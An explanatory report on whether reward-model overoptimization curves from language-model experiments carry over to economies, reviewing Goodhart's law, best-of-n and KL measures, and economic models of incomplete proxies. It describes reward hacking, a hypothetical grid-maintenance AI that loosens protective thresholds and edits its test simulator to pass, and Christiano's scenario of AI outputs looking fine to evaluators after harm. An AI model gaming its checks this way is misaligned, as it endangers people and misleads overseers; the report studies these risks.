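# Can laboratory reward overoptimization curves be extrapolated to economies?

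## What is a reward overoptimization curve?

A reward overoptimization curve is a graph of how the quality of a system's output changes as engineers optimize the system harder for an imperfect measure of that quality. The quality improves at first, levels off and then gets worse, while the measure keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced the standard version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Working with language models at OpenAI, they found that two short formulas fit both the rise and the fall in quality. Economies also reward people for hitting measures that stand in for something harder to observe, and some writers expect the same pattern there.

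### Proxies, targets and Goodhart's law

Parents and governments want schools to educate children, but they can't measure education directly, so they set a test and reward schools for the scores. Educated children are the target, meaning what people want from the activity. The test score is the proxy, the measurable stand-in that earns the reward. The proxy gap is the amount by which the scores overstate what the children have learned.

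When the school first tries to raise its scores, the gap may hardly matter. Teachers cover parts of the syllabus they used to skip, and scores rise because the children learn more. Once the easy improvements in teaching run out, teachers turn to drilling the format of the questions. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skill, after which scores on two previously correlated tests will probably agree less. A teacher who goes further and alters the marks adds nothing to learning. If drilling crowds out so much teaching that the children know less than they would have under a gentler incentive, the school has reached overoptimization, the stage at which pushing the proxy higher makes the target worse.

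Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people use it to steer behaviour. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, in a paper on British monetary management, where he claimed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. There, "target" means the number people are told to hit, which this report calls the proxy. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, attributes the wording to Marilyn Strathern, writing about examination performance in 1997, while Gao and colleagues credit Keith Hoskin in 1996. Campbell's law is a similar claim about social indicators, and Manheim and Garrabrant think it arguably came first.

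Goodhart's law is a weaker claim than the overoptimization curve. When schools are judged by test scores, the law implies that the scores stop being informative, but not that the children end up worse educated. A school whose scores have become meaningless may still teach better than it did before testing began.

### Reward models

Developers of language models have the school's problem whenever they want "good answers", because no formula for a good answer exists. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, dealt with it in a way that later work copied. They wanted a model that writes good summaries of posts on the forum Reddit. They showed paid raters two summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and collected about 65,000 such comparisons. They then trained a neural network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The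 network takes a post and a summary and outputs a single number r, and training adjusts the network until the scores fit

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Raters should prefer a summary that scores one point above its rival about 73 percent of the time. A trained reward model can score any number of summaries without further human effort, so developers can use it to train a language model or select among its summaries at a scale no team of raters could match.

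The reward model is also a proxy with measurable errors. When raters had improved a summary by making it shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4 percent of the time, but one of the larger reward models in the study scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. A system optimized for this score will drift towards long summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how such errors affect summaries as optimization increases. They optimized a series of models to different degrees against an early version of the reward model, then had raters compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Optimizing for ROUGE, an older automatic metric that compares a summary with a reference text, produced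 the same pattern, but quality peaked sooner and at a lower level. Because people judged the summaries, the rise and fall in quality does not depend on the artificial judge used in later experiments. But human judgements are expensive, and the study had too few of them to establish a formula.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones. With overoptimization, the model does get better at earning the proxy score, even on new examples, but the score is an imperfect measure of the intended goal.

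### Measuring optimization pressure

To draw a curve one needs a horizontal axis, a number for how hard someone has pushed the system to raise the proxy. Researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the optimized one. Draw answers y from π, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under π than under π₀, and average:

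KL = average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

KL divergence is measured in nats when using natural logarithms, and it is zero for a model that has not changed. In a post on the mathematics of the subject, OpenAI describes a special case in which the optimized model keeps drawing answers until one falls in an approved set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the chance that a single draw falls in that set, so ten nats correspond to accepting about one answer in 22,000.

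The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-n: draw n answers from the starting model, score each with the proxy, keep the highest. The usual conversion is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this expression, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However many times one draws, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws, a condition that long free-form answers are more likely to meet than short ones.

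The other common method is reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. At each step, the algorithm generates answers, scores them with the proxy, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because each step starts where the previous one ended, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas under best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. Best-of-n therefore suits small amounts of optimization, and developers who want more use reinforcement learning.

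### The experiment of 2022

Fitting a curve takes many measurements of the target, and collecting that many human judgements was too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the true values. This gold reward model stood in for human judgement throughout.

A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model scored both. The researchers always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, used 90,000 to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning. The optimizer had access only to the proxy, but the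 researchers recorded the gold score along the way. They set the starting model's gold score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

Let R be the gain in gold score and d the square root of the KL divergence. The formulas that fit are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are positive numbers, fitted separately for each method. In both, a governs the early climb and b the later drag. The square root in d has a reason behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the starting model can raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). Even a perfect proxy could do no better than a straight line in d.

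Suppose, purely for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain peaks where the slope a − 2bd is zero, at d = a/2b = 2.5, and there R = 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. At d = a/b = 5 the bracket is zero and the whole gain has gone. In numbers of draws:

| n | KL (nats) | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
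| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

An experimenter could not reach the last row in practice. With these values, an experimenter who stopped at 60,000 draws would see a clear peak and a mild decline, and would know about the total loss only from the formula.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with exactly twice the peak distance for best-of-n. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails near the origin. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fit and extrapolated worse.

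They chose the best-of-n formula after looking at data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the new points followed the curve. This was an advance prediction, a harder test than most fitted curves are given. But the extrapolation was shorter than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because the formula is written in terms of d, which rose only about 30 percent, from about 2.4 to about 3.2.

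As the proxy grows, b falls smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count, and for reinforcement learning the same value of a works for every proxy size. Researchers can therefore estimate the height of the peak for a proxy of a given size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores, but the coefficients followed no such clean trend. Increasing the size of the optimized model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters left it with less to gain, but barely changed the KL divergence at which the peak came or the gap between proxy and gold scores.

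Gao and colleagues also reported results that bear on how general the curve is. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to fall from it, so they warn against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers commonly add to reinforcement learning as a safeguard, had no measurable benefit beyond stopping the run earlier. Lambert instead describes the penalty as reducing overoptimization at a given KL distance, but Gao and colleagues did say their result might be sensitive to the training settings.

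The smooth curve is also an average over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt can change erratically. One published example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best of 10 gave "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best of 100 gave an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. Best of 30,000 gave a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, the highest in the example.

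Later work has found the pattern in other settings. *Revisiting scaling laws* repeated the design at larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and n up to 8,192. Aouad and colleagues also studied how the best attainable gold score depends on the number of comparisons M, which the 2022 paper had left open. The score grows with √(log M), which rises by only about 40 percent when M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy rose and then fell as n grew on a set of school mathematics problems, where answers can be checked without a gold model. When the selection rule subtracted a penalty for answers unfamiliar to the proxy, accuracy kept improving as n grew.

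### What the two coefficients stand for

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four kinds, according to what breaks the link between proxy and target.

- Regressional: the proxy is the target plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest.
- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy, conditions differ from those in which anyone observed the old relationship, and it no longer holds.
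- Causal: the person in charge intervenes in a way that moves the proxy without moving the target, as when a teacher changes the marks.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with goals of their own, works on the proxy, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Gao and colleagues connect a with the regressional kind. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected true quality of an answer with proxy score x is

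x × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If true quality and noise have equal variances, half of each point on the proxy is true quality and half is noise. The gap between the proxy score and true quality widens steadily as optimization pressure increases, but true quality never falls, so this noise cannot produce the downturn. It does make the gold score climb less steeply than the proxy score early on, and the authors interpret the difference in slope as the regressional loss.

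They think b mostly reflects the extremal kind. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model will score longer answers higher without limit, even at lengths where extra words no longer help. Larger proxies have a smaller b, which fits this reading because a larger network should cope better with unfamiliar answers. Causal effects would look like regressional ones in this experiment. Neither coefficient includes adversarial effects, because the authors judged their models too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and they advise caution in extrapolating to systems that can. The reading of a and b is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment that removes one effect while keeping the other.

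### What the experiment holds fixed

Some of the curve's regularity comes from the design. Four features stay constant in every run.

- There is one proxy per run. The researchers train it once and freeze it before optimization begins. (They also derive a formula for a proxy that developers retrain along the way, but as a calculation under simplifying assumptions.)
- There is one optimizer. A single model climbs a single score, and no rival responds to what it does.
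- The target does not change. The gold model is the same network at the last step as at the first.
- The optimizer cannot influence the evaluator, meaning the person or body whose judgement supplies the proxy or checks it. The gold model fills that role here, and no answer can flatter it, tire it or alter its standards.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a framework paper with no new experiments on language models, distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, where people repair the evaluator and the system adapts to the repair. The 2022 experiment covers only adaptation to a fixed evaluator. It also treats the gold model's scores as the truth by definition, so the curve doesn't measure the gap between what raters choose and what people actually want. Any real system has this gap, and Gao and colleagues name its omission as the main limitation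 of their study.

### Numbers, shape and mechanism

Someone who says that an economy will follow the laboratory curve could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The strongest claim is that the curves apply quantitatively to economies. One could then fit a and b to the early years of some policy and forecast the level of pressure beyond which more does harm. For the school, this means predicting how large a bonus for test scores will start to make children less educated. Such a forecast requires a measure of optimization pressure that behaves in the economy as d does in the laboratory, and coefficients that stay constant as the pressure rises.

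A weaker claim is that only the curve's shape carries over. The target peaks at some level of pressure on the proxy and gets worse as the pressure increases further, but nobody can say beforehand what that level is.

The weakest claim is about the mechanism. Selecting hard on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors, so the proxy gap widens. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. The overestimate in the winning bid or answer tends to grow with the number of bids made or answers drawn.

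A proxy score can pull away from true quality without true quality rising and then falling. Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall inevitable for best-of-n and similar methods, but their theorem shows only that, under common conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as pressure increases. It could therefore rise and then fall, improve steadily, decline from the start, or fall and then rise. Wahi reports that, in a working system, someone revised the instructions to a language model and an automatic judge's pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new explanations used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the precision with which the system identified defects, its actual job, did not change.

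A curve of this shape can also appear when overoptimization isn't the cause. Learning in a school may rise for some years and then fall because the school's funding collapsed, while test scores keep rising. A graph of that school would look just like the laboratory's, but lowering the stakes of the test would not bring the learning back.

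## Why expect an economy to behave like the laboratory?

Writers who expect economies to follow the laboratory curve argue from analogies between machine learning and institutions, and from mathematical models of what happens when someone optimizes an incomplete measure. They don't usually fit the curve to economic data. The models are the stronger argument. They don't involve neural networks, so wherever their assumptions hold, they apply to a school or a firm as well as to a language model.

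### Overfitting as a model of institutions

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made the boldest version of the analogy in a 2022 essay, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*. He starts from overfitting, in which a model's accuracy on new examples first improves during training, then stalls and often declines, even though its training score is still improving. He calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law: if people optimize a measure effectively enough, what they wanted to measure gets worse.

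He thinks the same thing happens to institutions as they become more efficient. Schools that optimize test scores neglect the skills the tests are meant to measure. Paying scientists for each publication leads to incorrect or trivial papers and to collusion between authors and reviewers. He also treats capitalism as a proxy for distributing labor and resources according to need, and says it has led to massive disparities in wealth, with more than a billion people in poverty.

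Sohl-Dickstein warns that his examples may be facile, and the one about capitalism is the weakest. It describes a bad outcome without showing that the distribution of resources first improved and then got worse as markets became more efficient. He also grants that the world overall seems to be getting better.

The analogy suggests remedies. Developers stop training early, add noise or penalize extreme solutions, and he proposes social equivalents such as suspending trading when volatility passes a threshold, setting exams at unannounced times, and progressive taxation. But another machine learning remedy, making the model much larger, complicates the analogy. In a small demonstration, he fits models with 4, 10 and 10,000 adjustable parameters to the same ten data points. The smallest passes smoothly near the points, the middle one hits every point but swings wildly between them, and the largest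 hits every point and stays smooth. The damage is worst when the model's capacity roughly matches the difficulty of the task, and much more capacity removes it.

Taken literally, the analogy implies that institutions could escape the decline by becoming far better at pursuing their proxies. Sohl-Dickstein calls that a terrible idea, and he is probably right, but overfitting theory alone doesn't establish whether the decline or the later recovery should carry over to economies. He asks researchers to build formal links between overfitting and economics, so he seems to see his essay as a conjecture about the curve's shape.

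### Christiano's scenario

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives a reason to expect the problem to grow. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone, reducing reported crime or raising reported life satisfaction. It works badly for helping someone find out what is true, preventing crime or helping someone live a good life, because nobody gets a quick, reliable signal of success. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it helps people pursue measurable goals more than the others, and society ends up optimizing its proxies past the point where they track what people want.

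Christiano expects that, for a while, people will correct bad measures by improving the proxies and adding ad hoc restrictions. Later, he thinks, the system will become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about it, so repairs will also depend on trial and error towards some measurable goal. Eventually, attempts at large-scale reform will be opposed by "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". The laboratory experiment had no such opposition, because it optimized only one model against one score.

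A reader objected that AI systems with a detailed understanding of the world wouldn't need trial and error. Christiano agreed, and replied that only the humans would rely on it. They can train a system only on outcomes they know how to score, however well the system understands everything else. He also wrote that in this scenario the systems avoid obvious harm and produce results that look acceptable on video, even after things have gone wrong. If so, the evaluators could be well past the peak with no record showing it.

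Christiano's median forecast was instead that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that the intermediate stage would last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and reverse harms such as click-maximizing manipulation. If they had lost the power to reverse those harms, he argued, they would lose almost all control over the future. He thought neither case would produce the long, gradual decline that the curve describes.

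Some readers thought the scenario described the present, since institutions favored what they could measure long before machine learning. That history strengthens the case for the mechanism, but it also makes the lack of evidence for a downturn harder to explain, because an effect that old should have left records.

### Paying for the measured task

Economists studied incomplete measures long before reward models existed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer of a reward function to someone drafting a contract. Both leave things out when they put what they want into terms that can guide another party's behavior.

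Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modeled how to pay an employee who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Pay rises with the measured results. Working harder at one task makes it harder to work at another, because the tasks compete for the same time and attention. A larger bonus for the measured task therefore draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer should offer a smaller bonus than if only the measured task mattered, and when the unmeasured task is important enough, a flat salary can be best.

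Invented numbers show when this produces the laboratory's shape. Suppose a bonus of size s leads a teacher to put 1 + 2s units of effort into tested skills and 1 − s into untested ones. If children need both, so that the value of their education is the product of the two, then

education = (1 + 2s)(1 − s) = 1 + s(1 − 2s).

As s increases from 0 to 1, test scores rise throughout, but education rises from 1 to a peak of 1.125 at s = 0.25, returns to 1 at s = 0.5, and falls to zero at s = 1, when the teacher has stopped teaching the untested skills. The gain in education, s(1 − 2s), has the same algebraic form as the best-of-n formula. This resemblance is weak evidence, because almost any smooth curve with a single peak looks like this near the top.

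The shape of the curve also depends on how the two kinds of skill combine. If their values add, education is 2 + s, which rises with the bonus. If a unit of untested skill counts three times as much as a unit of tested skill, education is 4 − s, which falls from the start. Effort responds to the bonus in the same way in all these cases, but education rises and then falls only in the original example.

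Holmström and Milgrom's employer also understands the problem and sets the bonus accordingly, so would never deliberately go past the peak. The model produces overoptimization only if the employer misjudges the trade-off or isn't free to choose, perhaps because of competition.

### A fixed proxy and limited resources

The model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) has no employer who sets the bonus wisely. People care about L attributes of the world and prefer more of each. An optimizer receives a proxy that covers fewer than L of them and maximizes it, subject to a resource constraint that limits which combinations of attributes are possible.

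Their example is a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The table below uses these formulas with invented starting values, and keeps revenue equal to engagement and diversity equal to well-being.

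| Revenue, engagement (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early gains in utility are real because the system started with too little revenue and engagement. In the last row, raising the proxy by a final one percent lowers utility by nearly two points, because the optimizer eliminates all remaining diversity and well-being to achieve it.

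In this example the loss stops at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit, meaning that fully optimizing the proxy brings utility below any given level. An economy meets some of these conditions much better than it meets others.

- **The proxy leaves out something people value.** Nearly every economic measure does.
- **The attributes compete for resources.** At any given moment they do. But the constraint in the model never moves, whereas better technology can give an economy more of both the measured and the unmeasured goods.
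- **Extreme trade-offs become unacceptable.** If one pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result must be either impossible or worse than any chosen standard. It is enough that each attribute brings less and less extra utility for the resources it uses, along with some technical conditions. Diminishing returns are a common assumption in economics. One of the technical conditions is that the attributes contribute to utility separately, which is doubtful for something like health and income.
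- **Some omitted attribute can fall far enough.** This holds only loosely. A child can't know less than nothing, and a river can't be more than dead. Losses in an economy can be terrible without being unlimited.
- **The optimizer finishes the job.** The theorem concerns a proxy pushed to its maximum, or upwards without end. Economies stop somewhere short of that, and the theorem doesn't say where the losses begin.
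- **The proxy stays the same.** Legislatures and managers change measures all the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the guaranteed loss disappears once people can update the proxy or switch the optimizer off.

The theorem concerns only where the process ends, so it doesn't guarantee an early rise. Another of their results guarantees that small improvements in the proxy will improve total utility if the optimizer wastes nothing and the proxy covers the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use. Together, the two results describe a well-chosen proxy that helps at first and eventually does harm if nobody revises it. This is the best theoretical support for the shape, though it allows ups and downs in between. Without the no-waste assumption, the optimizer could ruin an omitted attribute for a trivial gain in the proxy, so that utility falls from the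 first step.

### How large can the proxy's errors be?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy fails because it leaves things out. A proxy can also be right on average but noisy, and then the result depends on the size of its rare, extreme errors.

The mild case is regressional noise, where the proxy score is true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If true value has variance 1 and the error has variance 3, options that score 4 above average are on average 1 better in true value, and options that score 8 above average are on average 2 better. About one in eight options that score 4 above average are worse than average in true value, but selecting for a higher score still raises true value on average, by less than the score increases.

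*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing an imperfect measure depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Normally distributed errors have a thin tail, so an error of ten standard deviations practically never occurs. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, enormous errors are rare but do occur, and anyone who searches long enough for the highest score will find one.

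A crude example shows the difference. Suppose a ministry ranks hospitals, whose true quality is normally distributed with variance 1. One ranking has the normal error with variance 3. The other is perfectly accurate except that one hospital in a thousand has a data-entry error that adds a random amount of up to a million points. The ministry picks the top hospital out of n. Its average true quality is:

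| n | Normal error | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | about 0 |

With ten or a hundred hospitals, the second ranking looks much better, because the errors seldom appear. But when there are ten thousand, the top-ranked hospital almost certainly owes its place to a typing mistake. The ministry would have seen no sign of this in the small trials.

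El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider how selecting more strictly on a proxy affects true value under several distributions. When true value lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, stricter selection raises true value until it levels off. When the error follows a power law, true value rises, then falls sharply and returns to the average of an unselected option. They suggest that in such cases, if the proxy and true value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 percent may be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The decline doesn't start this early for every heavy-tailed error. In another example, where true value also follows a power law, it begins only at around the top one in four million.

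If true value has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, the highest scores come mostly from exceptionally valuable options, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. An investor choosing among start-ups may be in this position, since a few successes can be worth far more than all the rest.

In all of these cases, the harm is limited as long as the error is independent of true value. A better option is then always more likely than a worse one to score above any given threshold on the proxy, so the options that do are never worse on average than options picked at random. Heavy tails can erase all the gains from selection, but they can't leave people worse off on average than if they had ignored the proxy.

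For true value to fall as selection gets stricter, the errors must be larger where the options are worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors, and the expected true value falls without limit as selection gets stricter. The same pattern could plausibly occur in an economy. A bank that takes hidden risks may report excellent profits for years because of those risks, so an investor who looks for the highest profits will tend to choose the most dangerous banks.

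It is unclear whether economic proxies have heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think feedback between an algorithm and the people it affects could produce them. They simulated a recommender whose users grow attached to what they have already seen, and chose its settings with a measure that underestimated this attachment. Across 100,000 settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the target, but the setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the target, while the best setting for the target scored 56,539. They don't regard this toy example as compelling evidence about real systems, and they list estimating the tail from a sample as an unsolved problem. Estimating it is harder for an economy, because researchers can observe the errors only where somebody has measured the target independently.

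### Optimizers that can bring about almost anything

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the far end of the curve, where the optimizer is extremely capable. Their example is an AI system that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Both changes raise the reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. A system acting at random would do little damage, because almost none of its changes would be accepted.

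They call an outcome catastrophic when its value falls below a threshold set between two reference points. The higher one is roughly the value of the world as it is, before any capable optimizer acts on it. The lower one is the value people would get if such an optimizer pursued an arbitrary objective unrelated to their wishes.

Their main theorem says how much information about people's preferences a fixed proxy must contain to stay above that threshold:

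bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable optimizer could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence that grows as the threshold rises and as the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective approaches zero. The factor 1/p appears because a good outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to rank the alternatives correctly as well as describe that outcome.

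The size of the bound depends heavily on the assumed values. With a threshold of 0.5, a lower reference value of 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or only roughly 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive numbers by supposing that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

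The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome is unrelated to the value of any other. A second version allows for groups of similar outcomes, but each group's value must still be unrelated to the values of the other groups. More importantly for economies, both versions assume that what people value is independent of what the optimizer can bring about. Economies probably violate this last assumption, since people built their laws, markets and technologies partly to make valuable outcomes attainable and harmful ones difficult to bring about.

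Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited capability can help. If options that looked equally good beforehand sometimes differ in value, then some proxy, optimized with some moderate level of pressure, will improve on the starting point, however little information about people's preferences the designer can convey. Combined with the main theorem, this gives improvement under moderate pressure and catastrophe under extreme pressure. But they prove only that a helpful proxy exists, not that the one in use is helpful. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, these results assume that the objective stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they find it, and they leave continual updating to future work.

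A small error in a proxy can cause a large loss of true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can wait at a stepping stone or move on to the real goal. Reaching the goal is worth a large amount M, but a long stretch without reward follows. If the proxy mistakenly gives even M/20 for being at the stepping stone, the agent gets the most proxy reward by staying there forever. A government that valued savings slightly for their own sake, and not only for what they can buy, would make the same kind of mistake, though whether the damage was comparable would depend on how slowly the real benefits arrived.

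### What each argument supports

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, see all of this as one phenomenon. They argue that proxy failure is an inherent risk in any system that pursues goals, including brains, organizations and evolving species, because basing rewards or selection on an imperfect proxy creates pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They add that the failure is often only partial. For example, peahens that judge males by their tails favor larger tails, but tail size may still indicate something about a male's health. Proxy failure in such different systems is good evidence for a common mechanism but poor evidence for a common curve, since a partial failure can leave the goal better served than it was before.

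The arguments therefore support different strengths of extrapolation.

| Argument | Supports | On condition that |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting in institutions | Shape, by analogy | More capacity doesn't reverse the decline, as it can in machine learning |
| Christiano's scenario | Mechanism, growing stronger over time | People lose the ability to repair their measures |
| Pay for measured tasks | Mechanism; sometimes shape | For the shape, the target needs both kinds of work and the employer misjudges the bonus |
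| Fixed, incomplete proxy | Shape | The proxy starts out well chosen and nobody revises it |
| Noisy proxy, thin-tailed error | Mechanism only | Error and true value are independent |
| Noisy proxy, heavy-tailed error | Shape | The target's own tail is thinner |
| Vast range of outcomes | Shape, at the extremes | The optimizer is extraordinarily capable and its objective is fixed |
| Proxy failure across fields | Mechanism | The proxy is imperfect and rewards depend on it |

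None of these models supports applying the laboratory's numbers to an economy. They measure pressure in units such as the size of a bonus or the time an optimizer has been running, with no conversion to the laboratory's units. Pure selection is the nearest exception, since a body that funds the highest-scoring of 100 applicants is doing best-of-n with n = 100, which comes to about 3.6 nats. But most economic incentives change what people do rather than select from a fixed pool.

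## What would have to match for the fitted curve to apply to an economy?

Forecasting an economy's peak from the fitted curve would require a measure of pressure that works like d, the square root of the KL divergence, and values of a and b that stay constant. Neither condition can be relied on even within machine learning. The rise and fall appears in many laboratory settings, but how large it is, when it happens and sometimes whether it happens at all depend on the details of the setting.

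### From one laboratory setting to another

KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, whether or not the move had anything to do with the score. A model that switched from American to British spelling would move a long way in KL but write no better or worse. Gao and colleagues note that some changes increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, while a well-aimed change can transform a model's behavior with little increase in KL. This is partly why they warn against using KL to compare methods, since KL works well only within a single method.

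The coefficients are specific to each reward model because they change with its size and training data. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with equal error on new comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size and training data. If so, one might estimate the damage from a new proxy, including an exam or an audit, by measuring how often it misjudges which of two options is better. They found only weak evidence for this hypothesis, from reward models that all shared one architecture and one source of labels.

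The formula has also worked in a setting it wasn't designed for. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, making each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on the Reddit summaries. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings of the penalty that limits how far a model moves from its starting point. Instead of using a gold model, they measured quality by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the new summaries to those in the dataset.

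Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew, and the reinforcement learning formula fit them with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the best-of-n formula, which is a quadratic in d, fit about as well. These data therefore aren't enough to choose between the two formulas, which give different values for how far past the peak the whole gain disappears.

The smallest model started to get worse almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. The cause of the decline may also differ from the one in the 2022 experiment. Rafailov and colleagues show that infinitely many models can satisfy the training objective equally well on a finite set of comparisons, including some that favor answers nobody compared. A good fit to the curve is therefore not enough to establish what caused the decline.

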